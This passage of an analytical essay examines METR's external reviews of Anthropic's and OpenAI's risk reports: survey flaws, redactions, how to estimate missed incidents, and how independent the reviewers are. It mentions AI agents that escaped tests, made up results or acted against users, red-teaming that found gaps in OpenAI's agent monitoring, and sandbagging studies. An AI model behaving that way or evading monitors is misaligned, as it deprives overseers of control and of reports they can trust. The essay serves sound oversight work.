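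Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording, and the coarse answer options, and its earlier research had shown that people often answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This is the same mistake as treating a blank guardrail field as proof that there was no guardrail, and it matters more in a small survey. In a hypothetical survey where all 15 people answered "no", the true share of staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 18%.

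METR had far more access for the August report, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had recorded as not crossed.

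The two positions may be closer than they sound, because METR called a crossing plausible but did not say it had happened. A field whose only values are "crossed" and "not crossed" is the same for a model far below the threshold and one that may be slightly above it. Anthropic could make the field more useful by publishing its estimate of how close each model is to the threshold and the range of reasonable disagreement.

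Readers outside the company can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

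The redacted report seems to contain much less information about the model's danger than the full one, so the public has to rely mostly on METR's judgement. Full access didn't remove the uncertainty. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

### Testing whether a record understates the risk

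In October 2026, METR proposed a two-part assessment of companies that would survey the misbehaviour already on record and test whether that record understates the risk.

The survey alone could be misleading. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. That is enough to show that such behaviour has happened repeatedly. But a company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents, so it may look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

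Two teams could estimate how many incidents a review missed by searching the same transcripts separately. Suppose one team finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%, so its 20 incidents are probably about 40% of the total, which would be about 50. The teams found 38 different incidents between them, so about 12 are probably still missing. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both teams relied on the same AI monitor, they would tend to miss the same incidents, and their estimate would be too low.

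No search can count misbehaviour that left no trace or hasn't happened yet. To study such misbehaviour, researchers have to experiment on the models, for example by rerunning an incident with some details changed to see how often the model misbehaves. This requires more access than reading transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. In a post from July, METR also set out which questions researchers should answer in such investigations and how they should share the results.

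Researchers can also attack the monitoring, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report finding several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has since said it fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

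### How independent the reviewers are

All of this gives METR great influence over what the public believes about AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic couldn't revoke. To show how close they are, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

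METR also depends on the companies for access to models and for free use of them, according to its website. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI companies, METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It was also selective about which redactions to dispute, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

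The terms of METR's work have varied a lot, even within a few weeks:

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could remove | What METR could say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review | It reported that there were none |
| Monitoring at OpenAI, 22 October | Code, monitor settings and internal documents, plus about a dozen interviews | Anything OpenAI considered confidential or sensitive | It had no right to describe them without OpenAI's agreement |
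| Automated research at Anthropic, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive unpublished data | Non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

If a company can block a review from being published, even the reviews it releases unaltered are weaker evidence. Suppose a company blocked half of all harsh reviews and no favourable ones. Readers who saw only the published reviews would underestimate how often reviewers found serious problems. METR offered companies a "silent exit option" in its pilot, which could have a similar effect if, as the name suggests, a company could withdraw without the public knowing.

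The November terms are better in this respect. METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence, but it could tell readers so, and they can take the gap into account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also committed the company to going further, in a passage that Gyges quotes, by giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Evaluators with such access could choose which transcripts to read, instead of relying on the company's selection. Gyges replies that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority.

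We can also judge a reviewer by whether its verdicts vary with the facts. In its reviews of Anthropic in May, October and November, METR agreed with the company's overall assessment of the risk. These three agreements can't show whether METR would have disagreed if the risk had been higher, though we would also expect them if the company was right each time. METR's more specific findings do vary. It found that the February evidence was inadequate, that the monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that a threshold might already have been crossed. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish these findings.

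When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it could draw on unpublished material from the company and on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. These measurements help check Anthropic's claims about its models' capabilities, but they can't show what agents did inside the company.

Gyges is right that METR can't serve as a regulator, since it can't compel Anthropic to hand over evidence or act on a bad review. But the stronger claim that METR's reviews are worthless as a check doesn't fit what METR has published. Legal authority would give reviewers more secure access, but it wouldn't show whether they can recognise a dangerous model. To test this, a company could give its embedded evaluators several models with planted flaws and several without, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its study of sandbagging, and publish how many of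 each they identified correctly.
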